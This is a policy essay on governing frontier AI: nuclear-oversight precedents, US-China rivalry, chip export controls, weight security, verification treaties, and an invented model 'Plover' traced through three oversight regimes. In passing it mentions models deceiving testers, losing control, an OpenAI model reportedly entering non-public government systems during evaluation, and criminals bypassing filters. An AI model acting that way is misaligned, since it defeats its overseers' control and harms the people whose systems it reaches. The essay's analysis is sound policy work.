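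Congress oversaw the Atomic Energy Commission through a powerful Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The committee had nine senators and nine representatives, its own staff, the power to write legislation, and a legal right to be kept "fully and currently informed". But it became a champion of the technology it oversaw and pressed the commission to build more weapons and reactors. Other legislators had trouble challenging the committee because they couldn't see the same papers. Congress abolished it in 1977.

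The commission had a similar conflict of interest, because from 1954 it both promoted private nuclear power and regulated its safety. In the mid-1960s its experts found that a severe reactor accident could be much worse than an earlier study had estimated, and the commission kept their work unpublished until 1973. The next year Congress split the commission, giving regulation to the NRC and research, promotion and weapons to a separate agency.

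Government control also did not ensure that victims were compensated. People who lived downwind of the Nevada test site sued over cancers they blamed on fallout. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled against them, because the law shields the government from lawsuits over its policy choices. Congress set up a compensation scheme three years later.

### Which lessons apply to AI?

Congress took 20 years to separate the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation, and it could act sooner with AI. The Commerce Department already has a conflict of interest because it both tests frontier models and promotes American AI abroad. A state-run AGI project would have a much worse one, because the government would build the system, inspect it and be its main customer. Any such project would need a regulator outside the department that ran it, with the power to stop a training run.

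The Joint Committee's history suggests that access to secrets is necessary for oversight but not enough. Oversight of an AGI project would also need a committee that included sceptics of the project, and at least one other committee with the right to see the same files. The history of "born secret" information is a reason to define secrets narrowly and give them an expiry date.

Other parts of the precedent don't apply to AGI. In 1946 the government already owned the bomb factories, so Congress only had to decide which officials would run them. Private companies own today's frontier models, and their shareholders, customers and staff could resist a takeover. Researchers could also resign and take their knowledge to another country. It would also be much harder for the government to reserve a model for itself than a bomb, because the model has civilian uses such as writing software and answering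 medical questions.

Nuclear materials are also far easier to guard than model weights. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes a large factory to make, and any theft reduces the owner's stock. A thief can copy a model's weights without removing the original, so the owner may not notice, and the copy can be copied again. The closest equivalent to uranium is advanced chips, which are physical and come from few factories. But Hastings-Woodhouse points out that an inspector visiting a data centre can't see which computations it has run.

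For now, the government could take over protecting model weights from foreign spies, the job companies do worst, and leave several developers competing under a separate regulator. This would provide much of the security benefit of a single project without giving one leader control of every frontier model. It wouldn't end the race between companies, so the regulator would need the power to make them all slow down together.

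A major theft or attack could still persuade a president to merge the developers in a hurry. Congress could prepare for that by deciding in advance who would sit on the project's board, which committees could see its files and when its powers would expire. Such limits would be harder to agree on during a crisis. In 1946, a spy scandal helped turn a bill promising open science into a law that made secrecy the rule.

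## How far does rivalry between countries limit the rules?

Even if a regulator could make every American developer slow down, it would have no power over Chinese developers. Opponents of strict AI rules often argue from this that the country is in a race. Their argument assumes that safety rules slow a country down, that its rivals will not slow down too, and that falling behind would be worse than the dangers the rules prevent. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has handled AI talks with China, said in June that the "biggest risk" was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

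### Does the race argument hold?

Many safety rules hardly slow development. Publishing a framework, reporting an incident or protecting a whistleblower takes staff time but almost no computing power. A review before release delays sales, but the developer can keep training its next model in the meantime. Rules on training and research are more likely to reduce a country's lead.

The bigger that lead is, the longer a country can delay without losing it. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before developers use a new model to help build the next one. If Epoch's estimate is still roughly right, one such wait would shorten the lead by at most two or three months, and probably less, because other research would continue. Repeating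 the wait with every new model could eliminate the lead if Chinese developers did not pause too.

But Chinese developers might not keep going at the same speed, because some of them learn from American models through distillation. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with Claude. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed US official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defend it as a standard technique, and American companies use it too, on their own models.

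If the US official is right, the race argument is somewhat weaker. Rivals can't distil a model they can't query, so if an American company delayed a release, the country trying to catch up would slow down somewhat too.

China also has AI rules, and in one respect they are stricter than America's. Since August 2023, a company that wants to offer the Chinese public a chatbot that could influence public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. A 2024 technical standard calls for a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample. The first risk on the standard's list is content that violates "core socialist values". The rules exempt research and internal use, so they slow Chinese products much more than training runs. But they show that Beijing is willing to delay its companies when it cares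 about the danger.

Whether falling behind would be worse than an AI disaster depends on how likely and how bad each would be. Bessent warned in September that "nothing else would matter" if China won (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Suppose, to use invented figures, that slowing down would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 4% but raise the chance of a decisive Chinese lead from 20% to 30%. Racing would be the better choice only if a Chinese lead were more than 60% as bad as the catastrophe. Some people would say it is, but few would say so if the catastrophe were human extinction.

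The figures also depend on what China does. If it kept racing, American caution would reduce the danger by much less, because a Chinese system could escape control too. But Bengio thinks racing to reach AGI before adversaries could greatly increase the risk of losing control. The race argument is therefore a serious objection to a long pause by one country alone, but a weak objection to most of the rules already in force.

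### Where safety and security want the same thing

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the model without its developer's filters and monitoring, so theft harms safety as well as the country's lead. Researchers at RAND, a think tank, grade the protection of weights on a scale from SL1 to SL5. A company at SL3 can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and the top levels are meant to stop attacks by states. As of September 2024, no company had reached SL3, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024).

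One simple defence is to limit how fast data can leave the servers. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte. A thief could copy them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours. If the servers could send out only one megabyte per second, the same theft would take more than 11 days, which gives the company a much better chance of noticing.

Testing models for weapons-related abilities also serves both safety and national security. A model that could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus would threaten China as much as the United States, and a company's safety team would ask it much the same questions as a security agency would.

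Detecting distillation is harder. Anthropic's figures imply an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a few months, so the company has to look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment details or thousands of similar questions. These checks can also help it find hackers, but they mean watching ordinary customers more closely.

American policy on model weights has been inconsistent. In January 2025 the Biden administration's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) put export controls on the weights of some advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the framework, and in November 2026 it formally removed the category for weights. The practical loss is probably small, because export controls don't stop spies from stealing weights. But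 the control could have stopped a company from voluntarily putting its weights in a badly protected data centre abroad.

### Where they conflict

Safety and national security conflict most clearly over whether to pause development. If a model starts deceiving its testers, a safety team wants time to find out why, but a defence official who believes a rival is a few months behind will worry about every week of delay.

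A description of test results detailed enough to help other developers avoid a failure may also help an enemy get around a safeguard.

People within each camp disagree about open weights. Publishing them lets independent researchers study a model, but it also gives a rival's army the model for free. Yet if American companies stopped publishing weights, users who want an open model would turn to Chinese ones. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that officials have considered ways to limit the Chinese models, including cutting their developers off from American technology and letting American companies host the models only if the hosts accept liability for security breaches. None of these measures would remove copies that people have already downloaded.

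Restricting foreigners' access to models creates another conflict. The June export order barred even Anthropic's own foreign employees from its newest models. MacroPolo, a think tank, found that in 2022, 38% of top-tier AI researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China, slightly more than had taken it in the United States. Excluding foreign staff might prevent some leaks, but it would also remove many of the people who could make the models safer.

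### Chip controls

Governments can control advanced chips more easily than software because very few companies can make them. Belfield points out that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

On October 7, 2022, the Biden administration blocked American designers such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China, as CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* describes. The administration also restricted sales of the equipment for making such chips and applied the rules to many chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

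Chinese companies soon found ways around the controls. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, officials relied too heavily on a limit on how fast chips exchange data, which manufacturers could understate or adjust after the sale. They also underestimated how far a developer could get with large numbers of weaker chips. In September 2023 Huawei brought out a phone with a 7-nanometre Chinese processor, although the controls were supposed to keep Chinese factories from going below 14 to 16 nanometres. (A smaller number means a more advanced chip.)

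The Trump administration relaxed the policy in January 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the administration began to review applications to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* objects that this gives China more high-end chips and improves its ability to build frontier models. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of the chips so far, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

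Chinese developers could also rent access to chips they couldn't buy. A company in Shanghai, for example, could pay a data centre in Malaysia for time on Nvidia chips without importing any. Export law did not clearly cover such rentals, according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief by the policy institute IAPS on the remote-access bill that the House passed in January 2026.

The Commerce Department's rule of November 19, 2026 gets around the problem by regulating the chips instead of the rental. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such companies have until February 17, 2027 to get a licence. The rule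 doesn't cover chips that never leave the United States, because they aren't exports, so the bill would still matter for American data centres.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the figures it works with. An H200 scores about 15,800, so a data centre can use about 760 of them to serve Chinese companies without a licence. At 40% of their top speed, 760 chips would take more than ten years to finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations. The limit is strict, but it applies separately to each data centre or group of linked ones. A developer might rent 700 chips in each of 20 unconnected data centres, which would suit many small experiments better than one giant training run.

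The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen that happen with one of the bureau's rules. Companies have until January 19 to comment on the rule.

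Congress may add its own controls. In December 2025 its annual defence act omitted a proposal to make chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones. A year later, lawmakers were considering stricter controls in the next defence bill and hoping for Trump's approval, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

Some of the best evidence that the controls work comes from China. Moonshot, a leading Chinese laboratory, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas chips, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). But Chinese models have stayed within months of the American frontier through four years of controls, and nobody can know how close they would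 be without them. Kaplan disclosed that most of the year's Claude models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which suggests that a rival with good methods could do a lot with a modest number of chips. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Critics object that the controls make China more determined to produce its own chips. Bessent supported this view when he attributed the lack of H200 orders to China's effort to build a domestic supply. If China succeeds, the United States will lose both the sales and the ability to use chips as leverage. But Beijing had already made self-sufficiency in chips a goal in its "Made in China 2025" plan, seven years before the first controls. The controls probably affected Chinese companies more than Beijing, because the companies had preferred Nvidia and now had to buy from domestic suppliers. Bessent thinks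 those suppliers are "probably many years behind". If so, the controls gain the United States some time, but that will do little for safety unless governments use it to improve safeguards or negotiate.

### Ways out of the race

An agreement could let each country slow down without fearing that its rivals would carry on. Bengio observes that nuclear treaties became possible because the parties could check one another's compliance, and that no reliable way to do this for AI existed when he wrote. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows the risk of relying on promises that nobody can check. It has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its germ-weapons programme after signing.

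| Proposal | How it could ease the race | What someone would have to verify |
|---|---|---|
| International inspection agency | Governments could see that others enforce safety rules | No large data centre is secret; declared training runs follow the rules |
| Treaty limiting training runs | Every country would stop at the same point | The total computation in each run, including runs split between sites |
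| Chip agreement | Countries that refuse inspection couldn't buy advanced chips | Where each advanced chip is and whether anyone has tampered with it |
| Allied project | Allies would share one effort instead of competing | No member has a secret rival project; all members protect the weights |
| Threat of sabotage | No country would dare to seek dominance through AI | How close a rival is to a decisive advantage; who carried out an attack |

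Belfield models the inspection agency on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which both promotes peaceful nuclear power and checks that countries don't divert material to weapons. The AI version would share the benefits of AI and monitor national rules. A separate chip agreement would encourage countries to join by letting only those with certified rules import the best chips. The agreement would start with a registry that numbers every chip, then add random audits.

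An auditor could also send puzzles to randomly chosen chips. If a chip that is supposed to be idle answers late, it may be doing undeclared work. Suppose a company secretly uses 10% of the chips it reports as idle. An auditor who tests 50 of the reportedly idle chips has a 99.5% chance (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) of picking at least one that is in use, without learning what the chips are computing. This method can't find unregistered chips. The IAEA had a similar problem in Iraq, where its inspectors visited declared sites for years and learned of a large secret weapons programme only after the 1991 Gulf War.

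The parties to a treaty limiting large training runs would also have to lower the limit regularly, because a fixed limit, like the thresholds in state law, would weaken as training became more efficient. Each party would be tempted to hide its best training methods from the others. Belfield assumes that progress will continue to depend heavily on computing power, and concedes that the proposals would be much less attractive if it didn't.

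The allied project would be a US-led partnership of companies and governments. Belfield proposes starting with a pilot, later merging the remaining projects into it, and finally negotiating with adversaries. The partnership might be more legitimate than a purely American project, but until those negotiations China would probably see it as a stronger opponent and speed up its own work. Bengio suggests a network of non-profit laboratories in several countries under multilateral control, which would spread power more widely but also give spies more places to target.

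*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt (a former Google chief executive) and Alexandr Wang (an AI entrepreneur), relies on deterrence instead of trust. They argue that no great power would let a rival build an AI capable of dominating everyone else. The threatened country's spies would find the project, and its hackers could quietly ruin a training run. If that failed, the country could attack the data centre. A government that expected this would have little reason to seek dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

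This idea is attractive because it needs no treaty. But governments may struggle to tell a training run that will give a country a decisive advantage from one that will produce a better office assistant. A government that attacked too early could start a war over a run that posed no threat, but if it waited too long, the developer might already have copied the weights to another site. Fear of sabotage would also encourage each country to hide its data centres, which would make inspection harder.

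### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Diplomacy is still far from any of these proposals, but it moved quickly in 2026. At a summit in Beijing in May, the two countries agreed to start new talks on AI safety. Former US officials told Chow that such talks would also help Washington learn about China's progress and weaknesses (*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). In New York on September 20, Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials, and the Americans kept chip controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

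Days later, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a regular dialogue and an alert channel. The governments haven't said who will staff the channel, which incidents they must report or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The same article reports that in June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. If it had entered a Chinese ministry's computers instead, officials in Beijing could easily have taken it for an American attack. A call from Washington would help only if they believed it, which is one reason *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for the two governments to talk regularly before a crisis.

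Trump and Xi met again on November 19, in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He also described the agreement more narrowly, as covering "major" military operations, which might not include a drone choosing a single target. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi more generally about keeping AI under human control. In 2024 Xi and President Biden had made a similar statement about the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can easily check whether a person approved a strike by the other.

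Bessent also expects the two governments to exchange methods for testing models before release, which could make both countries safer without revealing much about either side's models. But Trump has said he is reluctant to add guardrails because he wants to preserve America's lead (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026), and in Shenzhen he spoke against global regulation. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over chips remains unresolved. The two leaders plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

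### Allies between two suppliers

The shutdown of Anthropic's models in June showed American allies that they could lose access to a frontier model overnight, through no fault of their own. British complaints about the shutdown added to European worries about depending on American technology. In November, EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said Europe planned seven large computing centres for about €30 billion but needed at least €500 billion for its wider goal of technological sovereignty, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness* (2026).

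The November chip rule may cause similar resentment in Asia and Latin America. Officials feared that chips were leaking to China, so they added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, a treaty ally. Qualifying American companies' data centres in these countries are exempt, so a Singaporean operator may have to wait for a licence that its American competitor doesn't need.

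Few countries can afford to build their own frontier models. A cheaper way to protect against losing access to a foreign one is to use several suppliers and keep an open-weight model in reserve, which today often means a Chinese one. If the United States wants its allies to join inspections or a shared project, it could promise to give them notice before cutting off a model, except in an emergency. A month's notice would at least give a hospital that relies on the model time to switch.

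## How could the parts work together on a single model?

A treaty, a state safety law or a promise of notice to allies has an effect only when particular officials apply it to a particular model. The following example is invented, including the company, model, dates and figures, but its rules come mostly from the laws and proposals of 2026.

In early 2027 an American developer called Calder finishes training a model called Plover. Plover breaks into well-defended practice networks in most of Calder's tests. It also speeds up Calder's research by a factor of 1.3 to 2.4, depending on how Calder measures it. Training took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, so the state laws cover it. Calder is about three months ahead of its nearest rival.

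Plover could go through any of three systems:

- **Test and disclose** combines the state laws with the federal test that OpenAI proposed. CAISI tests the model and Calder publishes the findings, but no official can hold Plover back.
- **A civilian regulator**, outside both the Pentagon and the Commerce Department, can order Calder to correct a fault by a set date and fine it $1 million for each day it is late. Calder can appeal to a separate board. The regulator can't ban a model.
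- **Executive security review** is roughly what the United States had in the summer of 2026: a classified NSA test and talks with the White House, with export controls in reserve.

### March: internal use

On March 1 Calder's head of research asks to run 2,000 copies of Plover on the design of its successor. Under the test-and-disclose approach, Calder's chief executive decides whether to allow it, using the company's own tests. Calder sends California a quarterly summary of the risks, but perhaps not until the end of May. An employee who disagrees can complain to managers or to the state's Attorney General, but the work continues in the meantime.

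Executive review starts even later. Officials in 2026 asked for models as close to launch as possible, so for the first few months nobody in the federal government would have a say in how Calder used Plover.

The civilian regulator does better if the law covers internal use. If Calder had to give it 21 days' notice, the regulator could cap the number of copies of Plover and require Calder to log what they do, and Calder could appeal. But the regulator would have to judge how much Plover speeds up research, which is very hard to measure. After METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic, the range of estimates was still wide. In 21 days, the regulator would mostly be reviewing Calder's own figures.

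Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that laboratories publish how long each new model took to build and how long an independent team took to finish a review whose contents were fixed beforehand. If Plover helps Calder build a successor in eight weeks and the review takes eleven, the reviewers will always be reporting on a model that Calder has already replaced. They call the unfinished checks that carry over "review debt", and they don't think danger begins as soon as building becomes faster than checking. The company would list in advance the checks it must finish before its next big step, and would wait until it had finished them. Calder could publish such a list by itself, but with a rival three months behind, it would be tempted to shorten the list.

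### April: classified testing

In April the government's testers find that Plover can combine two unknown flaws in the scheduling software of several hundred hospitals. The software's maker needs until July to fix them.

Under the test-and-disclose approach, CAISI has 45 days to finish testing Plover, after which Calder may release the model whatever the result. CAISI can tell Calder everything it finds, but publishing the details would show attackers where to look, so the public learns only that CAISI has an unspecified concern about hacking.

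Under executive review, the NSA's director decides whether Plover passes the secret threshold, and the government can keep the model to itself for up to 30 days. Calder receives the results "as appropriate", so it might never learn of the hospital flaws, especially if the NSA wants to use them for spying. Calder has no known way to challenge the director's decision.

The civilian regulator would probably need the NSA's help with a test like this. If the NSA sends a conclusion without the evidence, the regulator has to sign an order it can't explain, and Calder has to appeal without knowing what it is accused of.

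### June: public release

Calder wants to release Plover on June 1, a month before the repair is ready. Under test and disclose, CAISI recommends waiting. Calder publishes a reply and releases the model anyway. It is at least clear that Calder made the decision, but a court could punish the company only if it had broken its own framework or misled the public.

The civilian regulator orders Calder to make Plover refuse this kind of attack before release. Calder's engineers need until June 20. If Plover earns $15 million a day, Calder can release it on June 1, pay 19 days of fines and still make $266 million more than by waiting. The order works only if the fine exceeds the profit from ignoring it.

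Under executive review, an official phones Calder and asks it to start with 25 approved customers. Calder agrees, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. Of the three approaches, this one protects the hospitals best, provided that officials keep the limit in place until July. But nobody has signed an order, set an end date or written down a reason. If officials change their minds on June 14, outsiders won't know why. A small security company that wanted to be among the 25 also has nobody to appeal to.

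### August: a military contract

The Pentagon asks to install Plover on a classified network for use in attacks on enemy computers. None of the three designs requires anyone outside the Pentagon and Calder to approve the terms, and the public may not learn them. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) drew on records that *The Intercept* had to sue to obtain, covering the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

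The only use Calder refuses is attacking civilian power grids without a person approving each attack. Under test and disclose, the Pentagon can buy another model or try to designate Calder a supply-chain risk. Under executive review, Calder has more to lose by refusing, because the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, will test its next model. The NSA might be fair, but Calder's board can't be sure of that when it decides whether to refuse.

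With a civilian regulator, Calder's next release doesn't depend on its customer. But suppose the regulator orders a correction to every copy of Plover. Under Trump's June 2026 memorandum on military AI, Calder would need the Pentagon's approval before correcting the military copy. If the Pentagon withholds approval, no law settles whether Calder must follow the Pentagon or the regulator.

### October: the hospitals

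On Friday, October 8, criminals get around Plover's filters and break into the computer systems of 40 hospitals that never installed the July repair. Ambulances have to go elsewhere, and a patient dies.

Under the test-and-disclose approach, Calder decides over the weekend whether to restrict Plover. Calder may not have to report the attack, because California's definition of a critical safety incident fits stolen weights, loss of control and mass disasters better than one death from ordinary criminal misuse. The civilian regulator orders Calder to block the technique within 48 hours. Calder needs six days, and the regulator can't switch Plover off in the meantime.

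Under executive review, the Commerce Department sends an export-control letter that evening. Calder can't tell which users are foreign, so it shuts Plover down for everyone, including the technicians using it to repair hospital systems. The Pentagon's copy, which has the same fault, keeps running.

On Monday, members of Congress ask who let this happen and get four answers, which could all be true. Calder's chief executive points out that the government tested Plover. NSA officials reply that they only measured its abilities. The White House says Calder chose the release date, and the software's maker says the fix had been available since July.

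| Decision | Test and disclose | Civilian regulator | Executive security review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Calder decides alone; California learns months later | Too little time to measure the speed-up | Nobody in government is responsible yet |
| Classified testing | The main finding is too dangerous to publish | Secret evidence behind an order it can't explain | Calder may not get the results and can't appeal |
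| Public release | Calder can ignore the advice | Paying the fine is cheaper than waiting | A request that nobody signed |
| Military contract | No outside approval | Nobody settles a clash with the Pentagon | The tester and the customer share a department |
| Serious incident | Perhaps no duty to report; no power to stop | No power to stop while Calder works on a fix | The shutdown hits defenders; nobody has to fix the military copy |

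The same four conflicts lie behind most of these failures, and older industries have had to deal with all of them. The comparisons with those industries are rough, though. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) points out that AI changes quickly, and that people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about what makes an aircraft airworthy or what a clinical trial is for.

### Speed against due process

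The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground a pilot or an airline immediately. Under the U.S. Code (2020), whoever receives such an order has 48 hours to ask a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), whether there is an emergency. The NTSB has five days to answer. If it finds no emergency, the order is on hold during the appeal, which must end within 60 days. Hearings must finish within 30 days, according to the NTSB's *How to file Emergency Appeals*.

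If Calder had received an order on October 8 under these rules and petitioned two days later, it would have had an answer by October 15. In the real case of June 2026, Anthropic would have had an answer by June 19, eleven days before the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Fable 5.

An AI appeals board would have to keep technical experts on call for cases that might come up twice a year, and it would sometimes wrongly put a dangerous model back on sale. It would also have few past cases to learn from, whereas the NTSB has decades of them.

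Somebody also has to decide what happens when officials miss a deadline. American drug regulation uses two defaults. A company may start testing a new drug on people 30 days after it files its plans, unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objects. But it can't sell the drug until the FDA approves it, however late the FDA is. A trial involves relatively few people, who are closely monitored, and doctors can stop it. By the same reasoning, if officials missed their deadline, Calder could give Plover to a few hospital software companies but couldn't publish its weights. An underfunded office could then hold up an open model indefinitely, so the developer would need a way to appeal against delay as well as refusal.

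### Secrecy against accountability

Aviation also has a procedure for secret evidence, with a troubling history. In January 2003, two pilots were appealing after the FAA had revoked their certificates on security grounds. A judge ordered the government to list the documents it was withholding and to let key witnesses be questioned. A week later, as the D.C. Circuit (2004) recounts, the FAA dropped both cases and issued new rules without the usual public notice. Under these rules, it would automatically suspend a pilot's certificate whenever the Transportation Security Administration told it in writing that the pilot was a threat. The court let the rules stand.

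Congress softened this at the end of 2003. *49 USC 46111* still requires the FAA to act when security officials identify a threat, but gives American citizens a hearing. According to the text on GovInfo, a judge reads the classified evidence alone, and the pilot can receive an unclassified summary.

A similar board could have told Calder in April, without naming the product, that Plover could break into a widely used product whose maker had not yet repaired it. That would have been enough for Calder to start work on a filter. To avoid one-sided hearings like those of the surveillance court, the board would need advocates with security clearances to argue for the company. They would need to be cleared before an emergency, since vetting can take many months.

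Secrecy also leaves out people who need to protect themselves. On April 7, 2026, the treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve privately briefed the heads of five large banks about Mythos, according to Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*. There were good reasons for a small meeting, but thousands of smaller banks also run flawed software.

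After release, medicine is much more open. Rost rates the FDA's oversight of AI medical devices as strong on accountability because the agency publishes summaries of its decisions, keeps a database of reported harms, and can order recalls. Most of those devices are narrow systems that its reviewers can still evaluate, so the FDA might do worse with a model like Plover. *Beyond Training* (2026) recommends the same kind of reporting for AI, run by a regulator and designed to pick out rare, severe problems among many minor ones. A hospital could then report a strange login directly to the regulator in September, without relying on Calder to pass it on. The regulator would have to pay people to sort through many false alarms.

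### Promotion against regulation

The FAA had a duty to promote aviation as well as regulate it until 1996, when Congress removed most of the duty to promote after a ValuJet crash killed 110 people. The Commerce Department's work on AI has the same conflict between promotion and regulation, and the usual remedy is a separate regulator.

Separation is not enough if the regulator hands its work back to the industry. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the FAA delegated so much of its work on the 737 MAX that Boeing certified 96% of the aircraft's parts itself, even though *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites aviation as an industry that rejects self-certification by manufacturers. After two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, Congress limited such delegation in 2020. The FAA had delegated partly because Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft best, and an AI regulator would have the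 same reason to rely on Calder's staff.

It also matters who pays the inspector. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions of dollars, and Andersen approved accounts that hid the company's losses. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that all laboratories pay into a common fund run by an independent body, so that none of them pays its own inspectors directly.

Even independent inspectors have to be willing to act. Swiss supervisors worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of their powers, but never the strongest. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Three large American banks failed the same year, and their regulators accepted that poor supervision was partly to blame.

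This would mostly require money and staff. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), the Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, compared with $15 million at the time. ABC News later put CAISI's budget at $10 million. A regulator outside the Commerce Department would also have less easy access to developers, who cooperate more readily with officials who help them sell abroad.

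### The state as regulator and as customer

The United States often governs AI by deciding what to buy. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that the government picks the companies whose systems it will depend on and sets their terms, rather than regulating AI from the outside. Technology companies have responded by pitching safety ideas to keep federal contracts coming, as Tucker (2026) described in August in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*.

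Buying a model gives the government knowledge and influence. A customer that runs a model every day finds faults that a 30-day test misses, and it can insist on a repair without waiting for Congress. But a customer can become dependent on its supplier. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, write that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement for Anthropic months after excluding it.

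A government that depends on a product is badly placed to judge it. In mid-July 2026 the Air Force told major contractors to remove Anthropic's products from software for weapons and control systems by September 1, but within a month it told them to disregard the instruction for now. The NSA was still using Mythos during this time. *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) reports that senior NSA officials highly valued it for finding flaws in the Pentagon's own systems, and that officials were also testing how well it could break into protected foreign networks. An agency that wants to use a model for its own hacking could be too lenient with it, or too slow to let others use it.

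A similar dispute arose over military medicine in 2017. A defence bill would have let the Pentagon authorise drugs and devices for its troops, partly because soldiers were waiting for freeze-dried plasma, which can save people who are bleeding to death. The FDA objected. Congress then passed a law that left the decision with the FDA but let the Pentagon ask for a faster review, and the FDA authorised the plasma for military use in July 2018.

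The same arrangement would suit Plover. The Pentagon would choose what to buy and how to fight, while the civilian regulator would decide whether the model had a dangerous fault. The Pentagon could ask for an urgent review, and could keep a faulty model running only if the defence secretary signed a waiver and sent it to the intelligence and defence committees. Officials negotiating a contract would have no part in judging the supplier's safety. This would slow the armed forces down, sometimes during a war, and the government would need two sets of experts when it already struggles to hire one.

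### One controller or several?

Splitting the work like this is a form of what political scientists call polycentric governance, in which several partly independent bodies each have some power and watch one another. Rosenbacke and colleagues think it suits frontier AI because no organisation controls the whole chain from chips to customers. Laboratories can publish their rules, legislatures can attach conditions to budgets, investors can withhold money and hospitals can refuse to buy. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) adds that separate bodies can try different rules and learn faster, and that several bodies are harder to capture than one.

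The benefit of multiple checks depends on how independent they are. Suppose three bodies check Plover, and each misses a dangerous fault 20% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, all three will miss it only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). But suppose they all rely on Calder's data, and that data leads all three to miss the fault in one case out of ten. The chance that all three miss it rises to 10.7% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008), so the second and third checkers add much less than they seemed to. Extra vetoes also block more safe models. If each body wrongly blocks a safe model 5% of the time, and these errors are unrelated, at least one of the three will block it about 14% of the time.

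The other objection is that divided authority lets each party blame another, as everyone did on the Monday after the hospital attack. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) warns that a mixture of laws, international standards and company rules can leave gaps in accountability. Rost found both a benefit and a drawback of divided authority in American sentencing software. States and courts make their own decisions, so no single failure can spread to the whole country, but no national body tracks the errors.

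"Who Can Say No?", by Rosenbacke and colleagues, partly answers the objection. It proposes that one named person be accountable for approving each important decision, even if several people could block it. In a rocket launch, for example, any station can hold the rocket by reporting "no-go". The paper also proposes a supervisor inside each laboratory, with a published list of actions the supervisor could stop and a fast appeal process for the company. Only an independent body could extend an emergency stop.

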